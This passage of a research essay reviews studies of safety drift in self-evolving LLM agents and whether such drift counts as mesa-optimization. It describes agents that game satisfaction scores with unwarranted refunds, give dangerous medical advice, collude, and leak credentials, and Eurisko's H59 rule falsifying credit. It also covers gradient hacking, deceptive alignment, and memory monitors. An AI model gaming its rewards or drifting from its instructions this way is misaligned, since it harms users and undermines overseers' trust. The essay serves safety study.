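Length alone made little difference, so the content of the experience was responsible. Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved ordinary procedures, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. The records contained examples of how to finish tasks but none of declining one.

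Some of the lost safety had come only from the agent's incompetence. On a test with household robots, 39% of the changed cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet arose mainly because experience fixed the format of the agent's output. Previously, it had failed to carry out those harmful instructions because its commands were malformed. An agent can make this improvement, or develop the habit of going ahead with a task, without acquiring a new goal.

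### A refund for a customer who asked a question

Shao and colleagues also studied a customer-service agent whose prompt defined an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score was 90 or higher. Its memory contained three successful cases, three failures, and these figures:

| Action | Past success rate | Average satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 99.5% | 98 |
| Offer an alternative | 10% | 45 |
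| Pass to a human | 5% | 30 |
| Explain the policy | 2% | 15 |

Two of the three successful refunds had gone to customers with a late package or a product in the wrong color. The third had gone to someone who had only asked about the return policy, and who was surprised but gave a score of 99. The researchers then asked about the exchange policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's most recent order at the company's expense and did not explain the policy. It justified the refund by the 99.5% success rate and the poor record of explanations.

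Shao and colleagues describe this as goal drift, from solving customers' problems to maximizing scores. But the prompt had made the score the measure of success before the agent read any memories. The memories added a belief about which action would achieve success, and by that measure a 99.5% chance is better than a 2% chance. They also outweighed the model's trained judgment about what a service agent should do. The objective the agent acted on came to depend more on the score and less on that judgment, but this did not require a new goal.

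Every entry in a log like this one could be accurate, unlike the false entry that gave H59 its rating. A protected evaluator would therefore not have helped, because customers do like refunds.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the example shows how models respond to a skewed record but not how often such records arise. They tested seven models on 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. No model made an unsafe choice without the memories, but with them the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%. The rate varied greatly between models. In one run, the automated judge counted 14 unsafe choices out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

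In one medical case, the agent's memory recorded very low scores from users it had sent to an emergency room for problems that turned out to be minor. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a bullet wound in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. Claude Sonnet 4, given a similar question, told the user to call emergency services and explained that safety had to come before satisfaction scores. The model's training can therefore override the record when the danger is obvious. User scores would not correct a mistake like Gemini's, because a patient who dies after bad advice cannot submit a rating.

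In another experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up memories over 100 rounds of simulated conversations with customers. The researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. This suggests that an agent can generalize from a single rewarded mistake.

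The evidence is thin, though, because Shao and colleagues report one run and few test questions. They also leave unclear what the simulated customers rewarded, because the rating prompt they print is for a shopper who gives high scores only when a salesperson lies about a drone, which does not fit the refund story.

### Tools and workflows outside their original setting

A saved tool can cause harm even if nobody rates it. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but involved a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check. Shao and colleagues report no results for agents that started the second task without a saved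 tool, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from reuse rather than the models' usual carelessness about security.

Another of the researchers' examples shows more clearly how reuse can go wrong. An agent wrote a tool that made two folders identical, which was what the user wanted for a test system. When later asked to update a single database file in a live system, the agent reused the tool, which would have deleted all the other settings files in the folder. The agent still aimed to update the file, but it misjudged what the tool was suitable for.

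Agents were also poor at judging tools that other people had written. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and told agents to package them as tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. This is a serious weakness rather than drift, because the agents had been no better at the task before.

In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems, and kept the version with the best results. The agent's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On requests for malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

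The winning workflow looked harmless. It made three separate attempts at a problem and then had the model choose the most consistent answer. Simple arithmetic could explain much of the fall in refusals. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step chooses code whenever at least one attempt contains some. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, which has a probability of

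$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This is close to the 5.6% that the researchers observed, though real attempts are not independent, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others. In one example, the final step also chose a more complete malicious program over two incomplete ones. AFlow had selected for correct code, and the resulting workflow also rarely ends in a refusal.

### Drift from a history of rewards

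In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent may abandon the behavior it learned in training once its experience shows that other behavior brings higher rewards. In their experiments, each new prompt included the agent's earlier decisions and the rewards it had received. Some of the models were first trained with DPO or GRPO, which adjust the weights to favor desired behavior. The weights then stayed fixed, so any later change in behavior came from the history in the prompt.

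In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers gave the agents up to five easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then tested them on hard ones:

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, five first | Accuracy, none first | Accuracy, five first |
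|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Han and colleagues describe this kind of drift as a shift toward self-interested strategies, but the agents ended up earning less on the hard problems. If an agent has accuracy *a* and uses the tool on a share *u* of them, its average reward per hard problem is

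$$\bar{R} = 5a - 0.7u - 0.2(1-u)$$

For the GRPO model this falls from about 2.47 to 1.97, and it also falls for the other three. The agents gained much less by using the tool less than they lost through wrong answers. They had carried a habit that worked on easy problems over to hard ones where it did not, much as an overgeneral rule in a classifier system applies its action in the wrong state. An agent whose goal had become reward would have kept using the tool where doing so increased its reward.

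The second experiment was a game for eight agents, who chose in each round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%. The others kept what they had. An agent that expects collusion to succeed with probability *p* gains on average by joining in when

$$1.2p + 0.8(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When success required only two or four colluders, collusion became more common over three rounds. When it required six or eight, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero. Training reduced collusion at the start. With a threshold of four, the initial rate was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO, but the rates later rebounded. The agents could have kept the same objective of gaining capital throughout and changed only their estimate of *p*. That would explain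 why the same process increased collusion at low thresholds and nearly eliminated it at high ones.

A third experiment partly contradicts the idea that training gives little protection. Groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Agents based on Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly moved the number the wrong way or left it unchanged, but those with DPO training consistently committed few such violations.

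### Following agents over longer periods

These histories are short, and long deployments raise a further problem because the tasks may change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee's mailbox at the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Unsafe responses accumulated over time, even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

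To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, repeating this for eight memory designs. They counted a failure only if the agent with memory responded unsafely, the agent without memory responded safely, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record. With designs that searched widely through old records, the failure rate rose with the amount stored and reached about 30% to 50% in simulated medical and university offices. With a design that used only recent records, the rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Many of the test requests had already caused failures in a pilot run, so these figures would overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

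The failures were mostly leaks and mix-ups, as when an assistant might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's file. The upward trend persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The researchers also tested agents that work on a user's computer. As these agents stored more routine notes, they exposed passwords and other credentials more often, though the increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents were following their own earlier notes with less scrutiny, and nothing suggests that exposing credentials had become one of their goals.

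Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps as the agents stored more harmless experience. Safety fell early and then leveled off, and none of the seven models returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further, though apparently much more gradually than at first. These results suggest that such agents do not correct themselves with more experience.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) linked later failures to particular updates. It paired each self-changing agent with an otherwise identical one that could not save changes, and gave both 48 sequences of office and household tasks. The self-changing agents usually completed more of the later tasks, but they also disclosed private information, asserted things they had not checked, or acted without permission where their counterparts did not. Because the researchers revised the tasks to look for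 this difference, the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are. In a typical case, an agent learned to be more thorough for one user and later gave another recipient access details that the task did not require.

### Testing the goal itself

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of change in an agent's memory. In semantic drift the stored facts become less accurate, in procedural drift the agent settles into poor methods, and in goal drift its behavior moves away from its original instructions. This definition of goal drift is too broad to establish that an agent's objective has changed, because inaccurate facts or poor methods can also lead an agent away from its instructions.

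In the refund case, researchers could run a sharper test by telling the agent that refunds no longer raise the satisfaction score. The agent should stop issuing refunds if it has only learned that they earn high scores, but it would continue if it has come to value them for their own sake.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to testing goals directly. The researchers told agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to pursue something else. Recent models mostly kept to the original goal, the closest result to a null in this literature. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, these models often continued in its direction. An agent might do this because it has adopted the other goal, or because it reads the history as evidence of what its user now wants. In either case, an agent that would have resisted the original pressure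 can still pick up drift from another agent's stored record.

### How much the mitigations recovered

The simplest remedy is to empty the memory. Since the weights have not changed, this restores the original agent, but it also discards everything useful that the agent has learned. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the benefits by telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. For the workflow, they told the final step to avoid unsafe answers. The last column shows how much of the lost safety each instruction recovered:

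| Measure | Before the change | After it | With the instruction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Coding memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memories of past scores: unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

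The memory instruction had a weak effect, but it did not reduce the coding agent's success rate on SWE-bench. An instruction to check outside projects for safety worked better, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%. Shao and colleagues recommend automatic security checks for tools that agents write themselves, but did not test them. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that mixes misleading records with harmless ones, also found that fixed instructions in the prompt were insufficient.

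Storing examples of refusals is another option. Zhao and colleagues found that this made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Agents that had tended to act now tended to refuse, and they still did not reliably distinguish the requests they should carry out from those they should decline.

Other methods are designed to detect problems before the agent acts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved records before the model responds. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures, but its reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Das and colleagues monitored the agents' written reasoning instead and report a low rate of false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a form of credit assignment that measures how much each retrieved memory contributes to a harmful change.

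*DoppelVet* (2026) reports the strongest recovery, from a method that vets each update before the agent adopts it. Over ten generations of updates, agents adopted at least one harmful update in 47.41% of runs without this check and 0.86% with it. The check still preserved 89.58% of the opportunities for safe updates. Without the check, safety declined at some point in 30.39% of runs but was lower at the end in only 7.76%, so later updates often undid the damage. These results are more encouraging than Zhao and colleagues', but they cover only ten generations.

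## Whether drift in these systems is mesa-optimization

Stored memories made agents less safe, but a mistaken belief or an overused habit explains most of those results as well as a new goal would. The same doubt applies to H59 and the other faults described so far. Anyone who calls such drift mesa-optimization, in the misaligned form that worries safety researchers, has to establish three premises:

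1. Selection: a base optimizer chooses among algorithms by their scores.
2. Search: one of the chosen algorithms itself searches for ways to reach an objective.
3. Difference: that objective is not the base objective.

An algorithm is a mesa-optimizer if a base optimizer selected it and it performs search itself. It is misaligned if its own objective differs from the base objective. An algorithm that does not search has no inner objective, so this comparison does not apply to it.

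### Eurisko's rating loop and H59

Eurisko meets the selection premise. Its heuristics are algorithms, and it ran highly rated ones first, made variants of successful ones and deleted some that did badly. Hubinger and colleagues write that the base optimizer in machine learning is "conventionally" some sort of gradient descent, but they don't require it. Lenat also deleted and rewarded rules by hand, but the premise still holds when people do part of the selecting.

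The case for mesa-optimization is weaker for Eurisko as a whole than for its individual heuristics, even though Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network rather than a part of one. Eurisko's agendas and loops did carry out a search, but Lenat wrote them, and the program's attempts to rewrite its control code only produced bugs. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN, a network that plans by searching a tree of possible futures, an optimizer "by design" because its builders put the search there. Eurisko as a whole is an optimizer in the same sense. Some individual heuristic may still have been a mesa-optimizer.

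H59 was not a mesa-optimizer. By Lenat's account, it only added its name to the discoverers of each new high-Worth conjecture. Nothing in his account suggests that it listed alternatives, predicted their effects on its rating or compared them. If Lenat had renamed the slot that held the discoverers' names, H59 would have kept writing to the old slot, and its rating would have stopped rising. A rule that searched for ways to raise its rating could have tried other slots until it found the new one.

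Some of Eurisko's components did search. The all-purpose methods at the top of its hierarchy of heuristics included hill climbing, which tries small changes and moves to whichever is best. These methods had low Worths because, Lenat explains, devising a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient than following a very general one. Selection in Eurisko therefore worked against the components that came closest to running their own search.

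This seems to conflict with the toy model in which a varied environment favors search over reflexes, since Eurisko worked in eight domains. But the model counts only the work of finding an algorithm, while Eurisko's ratings also reflected the computing time that a unit wasted. Suppose a specific heuristic takes one minute to run and succeeds one time in ten, so it needs ten minutes per success. A hill-climbing rule that tests 100 variants at a minute each and succeeds half the time needs 200 minutes per success. A program that penalizes computing time will rate the specific heuristic higher, even though it fails more often.

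Rules that started searches are a harder case for the verdict. One was the heuristic about finding fast algorithms for inverse functions. Another was a "very general rule" in Traveller that started a search for ships able to destroy the unhittable lifeboat. Each rule set an explicit target, but Lenat's loops and the other heuristics probably did most of the searching, so the rules are better described as specifying a search than as performing one. Even if they count as searchers, their targets served what Lenat wanted, since fast algorithms helped the mathematics and the new ship helped the fleet. The first rule would have become a small misaligned optimizer if it had kept the program searching for fast algorithms that nothing would use, but Lenat describes no such case.

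### What kind of divergence each case was

H59 is the clearest case of credit capture. Eurisko's standard for a good heuristic stayed the same, and H59 appeared to meet it by falsifying the lists of discoverers. If someone had corrected those lists and recalculated the ratings, H59 would have lost its high Worth.

Eurisko came closest to standard drift with the short-lived rule that condemned all machine-made heuristics. The permanent rule against replacing AND with OR also changed Eurisko's standard for new heuristics, but not every such change is drift, and this one appears to have moved the program closer to what Lenat wanted.

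None of the programs in the earlier sections is a clear case of a harmful inner objective that arose without gradient training. The standard example is still human beings. Correcting a record would not remove such an objective, since a person who has decided against having children does not change their mind after learning that evolution selected for fertility.

The timing of the failure also separates H59 from inner misalignment. A pseudo-aligned agent, such as the one that learned to reach red things instead of doors, does what its builders want throughout training and fails later in a new setting. H59 did no useful work from the start, and it got its high score through the behavior that Lenat objected to. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this failure can be described without an inner objective. If the base objective was Worth as Eurisko calculated it, H59 satisfied that objective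 almost perfectly, and the gap between the calculation and Lenat's intentions was an outer alignment problem. If the base objective was instead Worth based on honest records, H59 corrupted the measurement.

### The premises applied to the other systems

| Case | Selection by score? | Does a selected component search? | Different objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | Yes | No, one fixed action | Does not arise |
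| Eurisko's rule against machine-made rules | Yes, though Eurisko soon deleted it | No | Does not arise |
| Overgeneral and parasitic classifiers | Yes | No, a fixed condition and action | Does not arise |
| Hayek's agents | Yes | Only through an auction that people wrote | Bids can be wrong, but no separate goal |
| Policies under the success-story algorithm | Yes, by reward rate | None reported | Does not arise |
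| Gödel machine | No, by proof | Yes, by design | No, it uses the utility function in its axioms |
| STOP's improvers | Yes | Yes, because searching is their task | No, the caller supplies the objective |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 | Yes | Unclear, because of the model inside | Unknown |
| Hyperagents' meta agents | Yes | Probably, because improving programs is their task | Unknown |
| AFlow's winning workflow | Yes | Yes, among three answers | Slightly |
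| Customer-service agent with memories | No, records simply accumulated | Unclear | No, the prompt made the score the goal |

Hayek is a borderline case of mesa-optimization. Its agents learned the bids that the auction compared, so the program combined a search written by people with a criterion that came from selection. That criterion could be wrong, as when agent A1198 overpaid on puzzle 20. But a bid is an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to, so an agent that bids too high has made an error about the base objective rather than adopted a different one.

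STOP's good improvers search explicitly, generating several programs and returning the best. Hubinger and colleagues use the term meta-optimizer for a system whose task is optimization, such as a program that tunes another program's training. They say such a system can count as a kind of learned optimizer, but not the kind that concerns them. In mesa-optimization, search appears inside a system because it helps with some other task, possibly without anyone intending it. STOP's builders, by contrast, asked for a searcher and gave it the scoring function to use. The improvers that ignored limits on their use of the model were still raising the score they had been given. The most persistent fault in STOP, an improver that returned its input unchanged, involved no search.

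AFlow's workflow is the only case that meets every premise on a literal reading. An outer program selected it, and the workflow's final step searches three possible answers by an explicit criterion, choosing the most consistent one. That criterion differs from the base objective, which was correctness.

These two criteria agree on easy problems and can separate on hard ones. If a problem has two possible answers, and each attempt independently gets the right one with probability *p*, then the majority of three attempts is right with probability

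$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When *p* is 0.8, this is about 0.90, so choosing the most common answer improves accuracy. When *p* is 0.4, it is about 0.35, and the workflow does worse than a single attempt. A search program that tested workflows only on easy problems would select this one, and on harder problems the workflow would usually choose a popular wrong answer. This failure has the same structure as the red-door example, on a smaller scale.

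The result is still a technicality, because picking one of three answers is very weak optimization. The worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that can pursue a bad objective in new and capable ways. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured also had a different cause, since refusals would have fallen even in a workflow that aimed perfectly at correctness.

### Gradient hacking and genes that cheat

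H59 influenced the process that rated it, so it can be compared to gradient hacking. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term, defines it in *Gradient hacking*. A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if it pursues the base objective only to protect a different objective of its own. Gradient hacking occurs when such a system is able to "purposefully act in ways" that make gradient descent update it in a particular direction. For example, the system might make itself brittle, so that any change to its objective would also damage its performance. Gradient descent would then tend not to change the objective.

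H59 did not meet this definition because it had no objective to protect and no representation of how Eurisko calculated Worth. The two cases are alike only in that a component's own activity affects whether the selection process keeps it.

They also differ in how easily a component can get that result. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture as an agent inside a larger network that somehow changes the loss landscape, so that a base optimizer working on its own objective also promotes the agent's. (The loss landscape is the loss considered as a function of all the weights.) The unexplained part is the "somehow". In Eurisko, it was one instruction that wrote a name to a list. Gradient descent keeps no such list. If changing a weight *w* would leave every output as it was, then

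$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 0$$

and the weight gets no credit for good work done elsewhere in the network.

Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* argues that a better optimization algorithm leaves less slack for a mesa-optimizer to exploit. Its example concerns flat regions, where changing a weight hardly affects the loss. Suppose an unwanted component depends on one weight, *w*, and the loss is lowest when *w* is zero. If the loss curves upward on either side of zero with curvature λ, and the step size is η, then after *t* steps

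$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t \, w_0$$

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature λ of 1, the weight halves in about 69 steps. With λ at one millionth, halving takes about 69 million steps, so the component could survive an entire training run. Methods that adjust the step to the curvature would remove it much sooner. Eurisko also left a great deal of room for rules that contributed nothing to survive, because its scoring gave a rule that only added its name to a discovery the same credit as the rule that made it.

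However, greater precision would not remove a mesa-objective that matches the base objective throughout training, because such a mesa-objective does not increase the loss.

Biology offers a closer comparison. A gene normally has an even chance of passing from a parent with one copy to each of its offspring. In fruit flies, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter disables sperm that do not carry it, so a male with one copy passes it to nearly all of his offspring. Biologists call such genes selfish genetic elements. They can spread even when they harm the animal. Suppose a rare gene of this kind works in both sexes, passes to a fraction *d* of a carrier's offspring, and reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction *s*. Almost all carriers have just one copy, so the gene's frequency is multiplied each generation by roughly

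$$2d(1 - s)$$

An ordinary harmless gene has *d* = ½ and *s* = 0, and its frequency stays the same. A gene with *d* = 0.9 becomes more common even if its carriers have 40% fewer offspring, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 is 1.08, which is greater than 1.

| | H59 | Selfish gene | Gradient hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects it | Eurisko's ratings | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| How it gains | Adds its name to other rules' discoveries | Gets into more than its share of offspring | Acts so that training preserves its objective |
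| Does it have an objective? | No | No | Yes, by definition |

A gene is a better model for H59 than a gradient hacker is, because neither H59 nor a gene intends anything, and each has an effect that the selection process happens to count in its favor. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg similarly say that some of Eurisko's heuristics resembled viruses, though Lenat does not report that H59 had any descendants.

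### How Yudkowsky read the episode

The H59 story entered the AI safety literature long before the term mesa-optimization did. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, quotes Lenat's paragraphs on H59 and the rule against machine-made heuristics in full. He calls the problem of a self-modifying system that wrecks its own goals, or spreads content that exploits its goal system, "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". ("Friendly AI" was his term for AI that reliably benefits people.)

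Yudkowsky classes the problem as a non-malicious mistake, and his diagnosis does not involve a hidden agent. He discusses it in a section titled "Wireheading 2", named after experiments in which an electric current stimulates the brain's reward center. He thinks Eurisko's troubles reflected a low-intelligence walk through the space of possible changes. The program was less blind than evolution, but it could not predict what a particular change would do before making it. In his view, a moderately mature AI would recognize such consequences as bad.

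Lenat's work on simulated evolution, another of Eurisko's domains, supports this middle position. With random mutation alone, the simulation made almost no progress. Eurisko then found heuristics from past successes. One was that animals that had improved by becoming worse at fighting had also become more sensitive to nearby predators. When such rules guided mutation, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears, and progress was rapid. The rules used past correlations to choose better mutations, which takes more intelligence than random change but does not require predicting how a mutation will affect the program's own goals.

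Yudkowsky then rejects the "rogue subgoal" theory, which holds that a subgoal might promote or protect itself at the expense of the goal it serves. In his design, subgoals have no power to act. A higher-level process makes every decision by predicting how well each action would fulfill the top-level goals. Suppose the system estimates that a subgoal has a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. Changing that figure to 100% in memory would make the system spend more effort on the subgoal, but the higher-level process would reject the false figure because the extra effort would be taken from other things that matter.

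This argument is sound for a system with one decision process and good predictions, but Eurisko was not such a system. Its heuristics ran as code with access to the program's records, and no higher process checked how each one would affect the designed objective. A component could therefore promote itself without being a rogue subgoal. H59, for example, was a piece of code with an unforeseen effect, not a goal. The argument also does not rule out mesa-optimization, which concerns searchers that a selection process has found rather than subgoals that a planner has set for itself.

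Yudkowsky's later essay *Recursion, Magic* (2008) discusses Eurisko without mentioning H59. It asks why a program that could improve its own methods of improvement did not become rapidly more capable. Yudkowsky compares this with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster code. If such a compiler can use extra speed to find more optimizations, running it on itself might make it 20% faster, then 24%, then 24.8%, but the total gain approaches a limit:

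$$0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25$$

Each round yields only a fifth of the previous round's gain. He argues that Eurisko likewise stalled because each self-improvement led to too few new ones. Its changes were either "evolutionarily blind" or the products of simple rules, and it lacked the abstract insight that lets people move quickly through a space of possibilities.

Both texts are therefore consistent with the conclusion that H59 did not search for anything. But Yudkowsky was interpreting Lenat's published account and had no access to the code, so the two texts are not independent evidence.

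### Whether search is the right test

Some researchers would question a test that depends so heavily on search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger defended the test as deliberately mechanistic. He argued that a search selects strongly for whatever satisfies its criterion, so it matters that the criterion is a good one.

Whether a rule uses a fixed exploit or searches for one matters in practice. Lenat could defeat H59's fixed exploit by changing one part of the program, such as renaming a slot. The same change might only delay a rule that searched for ways to raise its Worth, because that rule may find another exploit.

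However, Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. They also define a behavioral objective as the objective a system appears to pursue, whatever happens inside it. H59 had one, since it acted as if its goal were to appear on every good conjecture. But even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so we learn little about a system from the fact that it has one.

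*Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski's response to the mesa-optimization paper, argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best, as an algorithm does when it tests many settings for a neural network. A control process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes, as a heat-seeking missile does. The strict definition covers only selection, so it excludes a missile that steers by a formula instead of comparing plans. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before they start to search.

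He gives a range of examples. A bottle cap has no sensors and does not respond to events. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with no target stored in any one place. A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world, and a chess program searches through possible moves.

H59 belongs between the bottle cap and the thermostat. It had a sensor of sorts, because it responded to the Worth of new conjectures, and it could act by writing its name. But by Lenat's description, it did not correct anything. If someone had erased its old signatures, it would have signed the next good conjecture without restoring them. A rule that checked its own Worth and signed more conjectures whenever the number fell would be a controller. It would counteract attempts to lower its rating, even though it compared no options. The strict definition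 would exclude this rule along with H59, which seems to be a weakness of the definition.

Demski later made the same distinction among learned algorithms, between mesa-search and mesa-control. He had already warned that an unwanted control-type optimizer might cause severe misalignment, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal. On this view, the absence of search in Eurisko does not rule out severe misalignment, because the population of rules could have filled with thermostat-like components that kept their own ratings high. People who looked only for planners would have missed them. H59 itself does not fit even this broader category, but it would have been more dangerous if it had changed in a way that made it fit.

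Others would say that all this is ordinary score gaming and needs no new theory. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* treats the problem of keeping an AI's reward function intact as the machine counterpart of wireheading. It concludes that the problem remains unsolved for rational self-improving optimizers above a certain level of capability, although many people expect such machines not to tamper with their rewards. "Score gaming" is the best short description of H59, and Yudkowsky's use of "wireheading" puts it in the same category.

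However, the label is too broad to replace the premises. It applies equally to a random edit that happens to raise a score and to a capable system that studies its reward function and looks for a way around it. Yampolskiy's conclusion is about the second kind of system, so H59 does little to support it. The label also does not cover standard drift, because the rule against machine-made heuristics did not falsify any score, and a component that meets a changed standard without falsifying its score is not gaming anything.

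### Why the language-model cases cannot settle the matter

The later systems may not offer better evidence, because their language models can read a description of their own scoring and reason about it, which makes the source of any goal hard to identify. Suppose an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine planned how to deceive its evaluator. The outer loop selected the agent's code, but gradient descent produced the model that did the planning, using text that contains many descriptions of people gaming tests. The case would show that a system containing a trained model can have a harmful objective, but not that selection among readable programs had produced it.

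AFlow's workflow has the same problem on a small scale. Sampling several answers and choosing the most consistent was already a familiar technique, so the model that proposed the workflow could have learned it in training, although the outer program still selected it. Eurisko, by contrast, would have had to build such a search from its own units.

Researchers also disagree about what happens inside language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* discusses a theory that GPT models learn from examples in a prompt by running a form of gradient descent on their activations, the temporary numbers that pass between layers. If the theory were true, this process would be an accidental mesa-optimizer in a real system. The paper examines two earlier papers on the theory and finds both disappointing. This early exchange concerned older models and does not settle what current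 ones do. Even proof of such a mechanism would not establish the difference premise, because the inner learning process's only objective could be to predict text well.

Changes in behavior while the weights stay fixed are weak evidence for the same reason. A network trained to play slot machines with unknown odds tries each machine a few times and then stays with the one that has paid best. Any good policy for this game has to depend on earlier results, much as a program that plays Pong has to track the ball, though some researchers describe the network's behavior as a learned learning algorithm. An agent that issues more refunds after reading that refunds earned high scores may also just be following a policy that depends on earlier results.

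Researchers could try to locate an objective by putting a different model into an evolved scaffold and the original model into a plain one. If the unwanted behavior stayed with the scaffold, the more likely source would be selection among programs; if it followed the model, the more likely source would be gradient training. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments included model swaps like this, but only to test performance. Agent 114's markers would be missing under any model, because the change was in the code. That would show that selection had preserved the fault, but not that the code had a goal.

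A cleaner experiment would leave out trained models. Researchers could give a rule-writing program like Eurisko far more computing time, let rules combine into larger ones, and inspect the highly rated rules for loops that generate and compare options. For a positive result, they would have to show that such a loop compared options by a criterion other than the one the builders supplied.

### Whether avoiding gradient descent avoids inner misalignment

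Eurisko's failure to produce a mesa-optimizer is weak evidence about whether a larger program built from readable rules would develop an inner goal. Evolution produced human planners without gradients, so gradient learning isn't required. But evolution had billions of years and selected whole organisms, while Eurisko ran for far less time and mostly selected small pieces of code.

A program that writes rules at random needs roughly 2<sup>*c*</sup> attempts to find a search procedure that takes *c* bits to specify. For a very short procedure of 30 bits, that is about a billion attempts. Eurisko considered only about a thousand new concepts in mathematics. Its changes were better than random and its notation made useful rules short, but at that scale it was still unlikely to invent a search procedure from scratch.

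Eurisko already had hill climbing as a unit, so it did not have to create a search procedure from scratch. Suppose a hill-climbing rule compared variants by how interesting they were, and a random substitution made it compare them by their effect on its own Worth. The new rule would search, and its objective would differ from Lenat's. If its Worth then rose and Eurisko kept it for that reason, all three premises would hold. In the March 1981 log, Eurisko made edits of about this size, replacing one name with another inside a calculation. Nothing suggests that it ever made this particular edit, but the absence of gradients would not have prevented it from doing so.

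Yudkowsky's 2001 discussion of evolution gives another reason for caution. He imagines a population of AIs that reproduce only by winning at chess. Their initial goals would collapse into the simplest goal that wins games, because selection erases any sensitivity to context that the test does not measure. The AIs would acquire an instinct to protect their pawns but none to protect their memory systems, since nothing in the test threatens those. He thought selecting components separately, each by its own test, would be somewhat less dangerous but still not safe. Eurisko selected components, and it tested many of them only by its own bookkeeping.

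Programmers who give up gradient descent lose its accurate credit assignment but get rules they can read. If a hill-climbing rule compared options by its own Worth, anyone who had a reason to open that unit could see both the loop and the criterion in a few lines of Lisp.

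## Whether a self-modifying system can be built to keep its goal

Eurisko never checked whether a change to its rules served the goal Lenat had in mind. A system that made this check before every change might not drift at all. According to a well-known argument, most sufficiently capable systems would make the check without being told to.

### Judging each change by the present goal

The Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function, so it would not adopt a new one merely because the new one assigned huge rewards. The same reasoning applies to systems that do not search for proofs. A robot whose only goal is to complete deliveries would not turn itself into one whose only goal is to have clean wheels, however well the new robot would meet that goal.

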